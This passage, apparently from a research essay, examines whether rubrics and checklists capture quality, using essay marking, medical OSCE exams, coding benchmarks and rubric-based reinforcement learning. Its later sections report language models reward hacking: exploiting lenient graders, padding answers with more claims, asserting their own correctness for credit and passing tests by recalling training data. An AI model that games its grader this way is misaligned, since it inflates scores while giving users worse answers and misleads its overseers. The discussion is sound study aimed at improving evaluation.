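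His remaining argument for overall judgment is that it can take account of everything relevant, including whatever a list omits, so the "fuller" appraisal is the "truer" one. That doesn't follow, because a judge who can respond to anything in an essay can also respond to things unrelated to its quality. The extra information improves the verdict only if the judge uses it well, and Diederich and colleagues' readers evidently used it in very different ways.

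### Contesting a verdict

People also want to challenge verdicts that affect them. If a housing charity rejects a chatbot because three lawyers preferred another one's summaries, the developer can't point to a specific mistake in their judgment. If the charity used the lease rubric, the developer could show that the grader overlooked the sentence containing the notice period. Publishing the criteria also lets people know beforehand what the judges will reward, which Sadler lists among the main reasons for analytic marking.

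Sadler replies that a rubric can conceal the real grounds for a grade. If a marker raised the criterion scores to fit an impression, a student who appeals will argue about those scores, although they didn't decide the grade. He thinks the "veil of rigour" around such a grade makes it harder to question than an openly personal judgment. He would have markers judge the whole work and then write out their reasons, and he would teach students to judge the same way.

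That improves on an unexplained verdict, but the reasons someone writes afterwards may also differ from what led to their verdict. Pollitt's form of comparative judgment doesn't require reasons, and its results depend on which other work is in the pool. GDPval is better in both respects because its graders gave reasons and compared each model's work with a human expert's.

Written reasons make a verdict contestable only if refuting the reasons could change the verdict. Suppose a lawyer rejects a summary for omitting the notice period, and the developer finds the notice period on the second page. The appeal was pointless if the lawyer keeps the verdict and offers a new reason. But if the lawyer withdraws the verdict, then including the notice period was already a criterion, even though nobody had written it down beforehand.

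## Whether a response can meet every criterion and still be poor

Sadler proposes testing how well a list of criteria captures quality by looking for two kinds of counterexample. One is work that is undoubtedly outstanding but doesn't excel on all the criteria, and the other is work that is clearly strong on every criterion but not of high quality. People can find existing work, adapt it, or create a counterexample on purpose. The harder it is to produce either kind, the better the list.

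The lease rubric does badly on both counts. Response C states all six facts and invents nothing, so it scores 10 out of 10, but it is four thousand words long. It paraphrases every clause of the lease in order and gives the notice period about three-quarters of the way through, in a paragraph on how to address letters to the landlord. A tenant who reads 250 words a minute needs 12 minutes to reach it, and one who skims may miss it.

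Suppose a tenant mentions having no car and no pets. A summary that leaves out parking and pets for that reason scores 8 out of 10, but it is better for this tenant than one that includes them.

Invented examples can show that work can earn full marks and still be poor, but not how often this happens. To find out how often, someone has to collect real work that met every criterion and ask competent people to judge it.

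### Code that passes its tests

Programmers test code with unit tests, short programs that run part of the code and check whether the result is right. A set of tests is a checklist that a machine applies, and code must pass every test to pass the set. Machines make few mistakes in applying it, so if code passes and is still poor, the problem is probably the choice of tests rather than the grading.

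SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems that users of 12 open-source Python projects reported and programmers then fixed. An AI agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that check whether it fixed the problem and whether it broke anything else.

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that studies what AI agents can do, compared these tests with the judgment of maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to merge into a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written, including 265 that had passed the tests. They decided whether they would merge each one. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

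Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, or 35 points lower without the correction.

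The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI changes about as often as human ones. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes. If that made them more lenient, 68% is too high and the correction is too small.

The maintainers rejected changes that didn't properly solve the reported problem, broke other code, were verbose, or ignored the project's conventions. The tests weren't expected to cover style, so a rejection for clumsy code shows only that working code can be poor in another way. The changes that passed the tests without solving the problem are stronger evidence, because the tests were meant to establish that the problem was solved. A higher test score could also bring little benefit. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, mostly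 because the code was badly written.

METR does not conclude that AI agents are incapable of mergeable work. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise a change after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. Newer agents may well produce fewer changes that pass every test without solving the problem, but any such change, whichever model wrote it, shows that passing the tests doesn't guarantee a solution.

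An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff reviewed 15 of the changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and one got the core of the task wrong. The staff estimated these four needed another 26 minutes of work on average.

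The staff reached these verdicts by checking each change for five kinds of fault, any one of which made it unfit to merge. This is also a rubric in which every criterion must be met. The study therefore compares a narrow checklist with a broader one, and a defender of rubrics could cite it as easily as a critic could.

### Correct code that fails its tests

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems.

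In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't mentioned in the description, so a working solution that used a different function name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered the repair of three.

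OpenAI picked these 138 problems because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. METR found fewer signs of faulty problems. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed change on only one problem. These results are compatible because OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged a few solutions that the tests had rejected.

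Even so, a correct solution can fail the tests, and a model can meet a flawed criterion by remembering its training data. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems and answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled an option from the project's release notes. The tests required that option but the problem description didn't explicitly mention it, so the pass was evidence that the model remembered the release notes.

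SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix these faults. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewing each problem, and kept 500. It later abandoned those and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. Thin tests were the human reviewers' most common diagnosis for 9.4% of the tasks.

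### Criteria for what a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed a benchmark to predict maintainers' verdicts. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", which cover faults that would make a maintainer refuse a change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of all the criteria it meets.

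Unit tests check whether the code works, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. On some complex tasks, another model adapts the tests to the solution's names and wording, which should prevent failures like the one with `get_annotation`.

One task requires that a single function print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would not detect the difference. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place, so a blocker rules this solution out.

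Lu and colleagues claim that their criteria are sufficient, meaning that a maintainer would approve any change that satisfies them, and they tried to refute this claim before releasing the benchmark. Each task's author tried to get a passing score with a bad solution, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, and also wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether it would fail. Sadler proposed nearly the same searches, but here the person searching had also written the rubric and might have missed the same things twice. The team reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, which would be a large improvement but would not guarantee that every passing solution is good.

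The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October with 43% more blocking criteria. It emphasizes thoroughness more, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. At release, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. They had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks and fewer blocking criteria. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. Software and language models do the grading, and the score gives partial credit for style, so none of these figures is the share of changes that maintainers accepted.

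While preparing the tasks, Cognition also found faults in code that maintainers had already merged. Reviewers often found cases the original programmers had missed, and one merged change contained a security hole. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution now differs from the change the project accepted. So when a maintainer's judgment of a change conflicts with a good rubric, the maintainer may be wrong.

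### Doctors who skip items on the checklist

Medical schools have been comparing checklists with overall judgment for longer. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between stations and carry out a clinical task at each, often with an actor playing a patient. An examiner scores them with a checklist, an overall rating, or both.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors. Each interviewed two simulated patients for 15 minutes. An examiner completed a yes-or-no checklist of what the interview covered and also rated how well the person had conducted it. The practising doctors received higher overall ratings than the students and trainees, but lower checklist scores.

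The usual explanation is that beginners gather as much information as they can, while experienced doctors quickly form an idea of the problem and ask only relevant questions. Beginners therefore score better on a checklist that gives a point for every question. If this is right, the practising doctors conducted excellent interviews that missed many criteria, which is the first kind of counterexample Sadler describes.

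However, this assumes that the practising doctors really did interview better. The participants also gave diagnoses, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the examiners may have been rating an experienced doctor's manner. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, later analysed the same videotaped interviews utterance by utterance to find out what experts do differently, which anyone writing a better checklist would need to know.

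The evidence for overall ratings is stronger in surgery, where examiners can also inspect the result of an operation. In 1998 Regehr and colleagues reported that experts' overall ratings predicted candidates' level of training and independent evaluations of their operative results better than checklists did. The overall ratings were no more reliable or valid when examiners also completed a checklist.

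Checklists have performed better in later exams. When internal medicine residents in four successive years of training took nine-station exams, checklist scores were as sensitive to training as overall ratings at most stations. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound. Both methods distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. The article suggests that this checklist may have succeeded where others failed because it scored each item on a five-point scale rather than as yes or no.

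Homer, Fuller and colleagues, in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, point out that medical checklists have changed since the early debate. Many now focus on key features of a case or group small steps into larger items, which can carry different weights. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* still finds that checklists often fail to show whether a poor performance came from a lack of knowledge, skill or reasoning, and that overall ratings are open to bias.

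### Bad rubrics or a fault in rubrics

Someone who thinks quality consists in meeting the right criteria can answer that each of these cases shows a bad rubric. A length limit would take points off response C. Thorough tests would have caught the changes that didn't solve the problem, and a checklist built on key features wouldn't have to penalise a doctor for leaving out irrelevant questions. This answer is correct for many of the cases, since nobody thought, for example, that naming a function `get_annotation` was part of writing good code.

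But if a "good rubric" is defined as one that never gives full marks to poor work, no counterexample could count against the answer, because each would only show that its rubric was bad. It would still be unclear whether anyone can write a good rubric for lease summaries or code.

To test the claim that no response can meet every criterion and still be poor, its defender has to choose a rubric and stop changing it. Other people can then look for counterexamples among ordinary responses and also write their own. Judges who haven't seen the scores decide which of the responses with full marks are poor. If they find any, the defender may repair the rubric but has to test the repaired version on new responses, because success on the examples already seen is weak evidence that it works on others.

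The judges must work independently of the checklist, since someone who has just ticked every item may find it hard to call the work poor. *The risks of thoroughness* describes a medical exam that avoided this problem because examiners scored 39 students with detailed checklists and gave another 57 only an overall rating at each station. A search for counterexamples needs both a checklist score and an overall rating for the same piece of work, so different people would have to provide them.

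The defender should also say beforehand how many rejections would count as a failure. Zero is too strict, because judges make mistakes. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes that their projects had already merged. Ordinary inconsistency could have explained a similar rejection rate for changes that passed the tests, but the maintainers rejected far more of those.

Finding no counterexample wouldn't prove that none exist, either. Suppose judges examine $n$ randomly chosen responses with full marks and find that none is poor. If the true proportion of poor ones is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest proportion that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

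$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 100 responses with full marks is poor, as many as 3% of similar responses could still be poor. This calculation applies only to responses like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover responses from a model that has since been trained to raise its score.

Medical examiners can already carry out part of this test. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, developed measures that identify exam stations where checklist scores and overall grades diverge too much. If bad rubrics are the whole problem, a few badly written stations should account for most of the divergence, and rewriting them should remove it for new candidates too. If new divergences kept appearing after each rewrite, it would seem more likely that no list written in advance could be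 complete.

The coding benchmarks have gone through several rounds of repair, and each audit has found more faults. This isn't yet strong evidence against rubrics in general, because SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro reused tests that programmers had written to check one particular fix, not to judge every possible solution. FrontierCode is a fairer test, since maintainers wrote its criteria for grading. Maintainers could check its claim that meeting every criterion is sufficient by reviewing changes that do so, without knowing their scores. The claim would fail if they rejected those changes more often than comparable human work.

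## What happens when models are trained to meet the criteria

Summaries like response C, which earned full marks while burying the notice period in four thousand words, may be rare among a chatbot's ordinary answers, but training can make them common. Suppose half of a chatbot's summaries are careful and score 8 out of 10 both on the lease rubric and from tenants, while nearly all the rest are careless and score 4 on both measures. One in a thousand resembles response C, with 10 on the rubric and 2 from tenants. The correlation between the two scores is 0.99, and someone who checked two hundred summaries would probably see no exception. But tenants give their lowest scores to the summaries that score highest on the rubric. If training made every summary like those, the average rubric score would rise from 6 to 10 and the tenants' average would fall from 6 to 2.

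GRPO, the algorithm developers often use to train models on rubrics, compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. After hundreds of these steps, a habit that occasionally earned an extra point can become the model's normal style.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this pattern into a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some starting model. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start:

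$$\operatorname{corr}_{\pi_0}(\tilde R, R) > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_0, R)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the trained one, $\tilde R$ the proxy, $R$ the true reward, and $J$ the average reward a model earns. In one of their examples, a designer wants to shorten commutes and rewards average traffic speed, because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys when people drive normally. In the simulator, training on speed broke that link and made commutes longer than before. Other researchers also apply the term to cases where the score rises but quality stays the same.

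### The case for rubric rewards

Rubrics can nevertheless make good rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. A stronger model wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. They mainly compared this approach with having the grader rate each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method did better by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so some of the larger gain could come from practice at satisfying rubrics. GPQA-Diamond's science questions are multiple-choice, so a model can't get them right by padding its answers.

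In the best method, though, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark out of 10 instead of adding up points. This is closer to an overall judgment made with a list of reminders. The reminders evidently helped, because when Gunjal and colleagues paired answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions, graders of every size picked the approved answer more often if they had the rubric, and the smaller graders improved most.

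*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used checklists for everyday requests instead of expert questions. A model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions that people had given chatbots. A larger model then scored pairs of responses on each item, helped by small programs for items such as a required keyword. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. This was the only method the team tried that improved the model on all five benchmarks. The gains included 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which test detailed instructions, and 3 on Arena-Hard, which tests general requests.

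The rival methods included reward models, which developers train to predict the response people prefer. The reward models did much better than the checklists on RewardBench, a standard test of such predictions. On safety questions, for example, they were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 71% for the checklists. Yet training on the reward models made Qwen worse at following some kinds of instruction. Training on one of them beat training on the checklists by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, another test of general requests, but in this study the checklists mostly gave better results. How well a reward matches preferences among existing responses is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

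### When the grader gives credit by mistake

A model's rubric score can rise without its answers improving, either because the grader credits criteria the answers don't meet or because the answers meet more criteria but get worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these two causes.

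They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics and formula, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training grader's scores came from the graders. The panel's scores were not used in training.

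Every 25 training steps, the team calculated what share of the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit, by weight, all three panel members judged unmet. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Models two and four times as large exploited the weak grader to much the same extent.

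Results on HealthBench were similar. The medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its improvement.

The team used a language model to describe 53,447 mistaken credits and classify them into three kinds. The examples here use a lease to illustrate each kind.

| The grader's mistake | Share | Example |
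|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the notice period and the date it runs from, but the summary gives only the period |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The summary tells the tenant to "follow the notice rules", and the grader assumes this means two months |
| Accepts the right topic instead of the right claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the size of the deposit, but the summary explains when the landlord returns it |

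The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested such mistakes more directly. The researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and used GPT-5.5 to delete whatever the criterion required, leaving the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation, and the rubric requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot says only that guidelines vary by region, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

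*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that models can also learn to earn credit by stating that their answers are correct. At one stage of the training it describes, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. GRPO relies on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so the rubric could provide no further training signal on those prompts, even if the responses differed in quality.

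### When the answer meets the criteria and gets worse

A better grader solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong grader against the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

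| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should include, such as facts, warnings and features of style. Only 8.6% was on things to avoid, such as false statements, and the rest fitted neither group. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell slightly for things to avoid. Warnings such as "consult a doctor" increased most.

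It is easier to list the facts an answer needs than to predict how it might mislead someone. Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria for errors to avoid in their model-written rubrics, but the trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without them. They suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria takes expertise because the writer has to anticipate the mistakes a model will make.

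Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 during training. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for things to include tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false ones. The panel's instructions tied the correctness rating to the number of errors, so a long answer could get a lower rating than a short one with the same proportion of errors. This suggests that the model may have become less accurate mainly by saying more. The additional false claims still matter, because a patient who reads more of them may come away with more false beliefs.

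Nobody has shown that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, which would require changing the rubrics' weights and retraining the model. The team also trained each model only once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which traces much of the problem to the combination rule, found the same reversal in medicine in three separate training runs. But training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse, since the paper's judges preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue even when they judged without a rubric.

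A more serious limitation is that no person compared whole answers. The panel's members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as physicians agree with each other, but only on whether answers met particular criteria. The judges without the rubric were still told to rate the five qualities in the table before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares a detailed rubric for each prompt with a short general one that penalises padding. Judges with different instructions might have scored the trained model higher.

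Overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02 when the team compared the same two models on HealthBench, where physicians gave 22.5% of the weight to things a response should avoid. That fits the proposed explanation, but HealthBench's prompts also differ from those in training, so the balance of its criteria may not be the reason for the smaller drop.

### Remedies

To prevent mistaken credit, Fan and Yoon make the grader look for evidence. For each criterion, the grader separately scores whether the response satisfies it, whether the response contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion then gets the lowest of the three scores. Models trained this way outscored models trained with an ordinary fixed grader by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points in accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering test, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on a hard version of HealthBench.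 The method also revises the rubrics during training, so the search for evidence may not account for all of the improvement.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step. They grade all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards are still comparable. Without this change, the training grader's score for their medical model rose to 72% on the hard version of HealthBench, while a stronger grader's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% and then fell. On the science test, the stronger grader's score fell more than 20 points from its peak, and by the end the answers were mostly headings and placeholder lists.

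Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger grader late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly changed, and scores still fell afterward, but more slowly. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave worse results than dropping none. The team ran each condition once, so the small gain in medicine could be due to chance.

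If randomly dropping criteria during training helps, it does so by making it less reliable to game any one criterion. A layout that satisfies only "is well organised" earns no reward on steps that leave that criterion out. But if every criterion is equally likely to be kept, their relative weights stay the same on average, so the rubric still rewards the same things, and any flaw it has no penalty for still goes unpenalised.

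*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for adding missing criteria to a rubric. One model tries to write a poor response that meets every criterion, much as Sadler proposed testing a list of criteria with deliberate counterexamples. If a second model agrees that the response is poor, another rewrites the rubric to catch the fault. For example, one rubric required an answer to name Paris as the capital of France, and an answer that also put Paris in Asia received full marks.

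After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad responses. The rubrics stayed about the same length, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

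Three small models trained on the repaired rubrics did better than those trained on rival rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons. Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't directly measure whether the trained models exploited the rubrics, but the advantage remained when the benchmarks corrected for length and formatting. The repairs depend on a model to decide which responses are poor, so if that model doesn't detect a fault, no criterion for it enters the rubric.

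Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, report that the total score can rise while the scores for some groups of criteria fall, because training favours the aspects of quality that the rubric covers most heavily. One of their remedies compares responses on each group of criteria separately. The other uses overall preferences between responses to find missing criteria, which makes sense only if those preferences reflect aspects of quality that the rubric omits.

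### Whether reward hacking refutes the definition

If a good answer were simply one that met the rubric's criteria, a model could not raise a correctly graded score without improving its answers, and reward hacking would be impossible by definition. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a mathematical version of this point. Skalse and others proved in 2022 that, under a strict definition, the only reward that nobody can hack is the true reward or a rescaled copy of it. Someone who says that a rubric defines quality is claiming that the rubric is such a reward, so researchers who report that a model has hacked a rubric must think that it isn't.

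After training, the medical model met more criteria, but its answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims, so it is hard to believe they were better. Someone who thinks the criteria define quality could still insist that the model improved and that the judges who preferred the untrained model were wrong.

A more plausible defence is that apparent hacking is often misgrading. A summary that tells the tenant to "follow the notice rules" hasn't stated the notice period, even if the grader says it has, so a higher score for such summaries is no evidence against the definition. Misgrading explains much of what happened under GPT-4o-mini and in Fan and Yoon's deletion test, but it doesn't readily explain the panel's reversal. The same three models compared the same answers with and without the rubric, and rated the trained model's answers better with it and worse without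 it. A defender of the definition would have to argue that all three misapplied the rubric in the trained model's favour. That is possible, since the panel's grading is far from perfect, but nothing in the experiment suggests errors large enough to reverse the result.

The defender can also say that the written rubric wasn't the intended one. Shan and Shao describe exploiting a rubric as overfitting to a single brittle estimate of the right criteria. On this account, the written rubric is only somebody's best guess at the criteria that define quality. The experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues can't refute this, and it lends the view some support, because the instructions to the judges without the rubric contained their own list of criteria. Perhaps the medical answers failed a better rubric, one that gave proper weight to relevance and accuracy.

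However, if the written rubric is a guess, as this defence implies, its score is only an indicator of quality. The developer then needs other evidence that a higher score means a better answer, which the definition was meant to make unnecessary.

Anyone making this defence also has to explain how people find out that a guess was wrong. Viswanathan and colleagues defined a checklist so that a response is acceptable if and only if it meets every item, which is as close to the definitional view as AI researchers usually come. In their first experiments, the trained model sometimes produced an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They suspected reward hacking, so they added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a way that suits the context.

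The team recognised the overviews as failures before any item on the checklist ruled them out, although the requests may have implied the new item all along, since someone who asks for a poem doesn't want a description of one. A grader can apply the new item only by considering the whole response, as with the condition that nothing else is wrong.

The individual criteria may still help define quality. Even judges without the rubric found the trained model's medical answers more complete, and completeness is plausibly part of what makes a medical answer good. Reward hacking is therefore evidence against defining quality by the total score, but not against including the individual criteria in the definition.

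## Whether separate criteria can be added up into a verdict

Someone who accepts that accuracy and completeness are both part of a good medical answer still has to combine separate judgments about them into a verdict. Most rubrics do this by adding points, which lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another. Whether that is acceptable is a further question about quality that can't be answered from the criteria alone.

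### Four combination rules

A rubric can combine criteria in several ways besides a simple weighted sum. An all-must-hold rule gives credit only if the response meets every criterion in a group. An any-one-suffices rule gives credit for meeting at least one, which makes sense when the criteria are alternatives, such as giving the landlord's phone number or email address. A rubric can also mix rules, for example by treating one criterion as a gate. A response that fails the gate scores zero, and any other response gets a weighted sum. The "blockers" in Cognition's coding benchmark work this way.

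The table applies these rules to the two lease summaries and to a summary that gives all six facts but invents a term.

| Rule | A: notice period only | B: five minor facts | All six facts, one invented term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All criteria must hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one of the six facts suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate on the notice period, then weighted sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
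| Gates on the notice period and on invented terms, then weighted sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Making the notice period a gate breaks the tie between A and B. A keeps its score and B falls to zero, although the wording of every criterion stays the same.

Raising the notice period's weight from 5 to 6 would also put A ahead, but a heavy weight does not have the same effect as a gate when scores are averaged. Suppose one chatbot always writes summaries like B, while another writes complete summaries for 40% of leases and useless ones for the rest. With a weight of 6, the first averages 5/11, or about 0.45, and the second averages 0.40. The first chatbot therefore scores higher even though it never tells anyone the notice period. With a gate, it would average zero.

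A rule that gives credit only when every criterion is met is more sensitive to grading mistakes than a sum. If a grader is right about each criterion 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a response that meets all ten criteria gets credit under this rule only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Under an equally weighted sum, it would still average 95% of the points.

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) uses language models to turn rubrics into short computer programs, which can contain any of these rules. For instance, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can reward other antibiotics and penalise recommending amoxicillin without a warning. On HealthBench questions, the best of these programs picked the better of two responses 53% of the time, barely better than chance and about the same as the ordinary rubric's 52%. A program can contain a sensible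 rule and still be bad at detecting whether a response satisfies it.

### Criteria that affect each other's value

A weighted sum gives a criterion the same number of points whatever else the response contains. But suppose the lease requires notice to end on a day when rent is due. The tenant then needs both the notice period and the rent day to work out when they can leave, so the two facts together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a formula can include it by adding a term for each pair of criteria:

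$$s = \sum_j w_j z_j + \sum_{j<k} w_{jk}\, z_j z_k$$

The product $z_j z_k$ is 1 only if the response meets both criteria, and $w_{jk}$ is the number of extra points for the pair, which can be negative. Sadler points out that six criteria have 15 such pairs and more than 40 larger combinations. The gate on the notice period uses five of the 15 pairs, because each minor fact now earns its point only together with the notice period.

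Few rubric authors could say what all those combinations are worth. Sadler argues that markers still consider some of them when they judge an essay as a whole. For example, good presentation doesn't make up for barely addressing the question. Markers may also unknowingly use something like a rule that every criterion must be met for one grade, and a different rule for another. Sadler does not propose replacing the sum with another fixed rule, and doubts that more elaborate formulas would solve the problem.

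More generally, he argues that being able to break a verdict into criteria doesn't mean we can add criteria up into a verdict. A lawyer who prefers summary A can cite the notice period as the reason, but we can't infer from that how many parking rules the notice period is worth.

### A threshold instead of a plain sum

HealthBench adds up points with no minimum. Zheng and colleagues chose a threshold for their Chinese medical benchmark because they thought that an average could reward scattered correct details in an answer that omits an essential safety check. Each case has 30 equally weighted criteria. A response that meets fewer than 10, roughly the average for the physicians' own answers, gets nothing. If it meets $s$ criteria, its score is

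$$\frac{\max(0,\; s-9)}{21}$$

Meeting 10 criteria therefore earns about 5%, and meeting 20 earns 52%. The 11 models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but their threshold scores were only 17.8% to 32.9%. Zheng and colleagues take this gap as a sign that many responses earn isolated points without reaching the threshold.

However, the formula alone would produce a gap of that size. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria, or 15.6 out of 30. If it had met exactly that many in every case, it would never have missed the threshold but would still have scored about 32%, slightly less than its actual 32.9%. Other results show more directly that some responses fell short of the threshold. Of the 27,500 responses, one from each model for each case, 2,608 met eight or nine criteria, and in 160 of the 2,500 cases no model reached ten.

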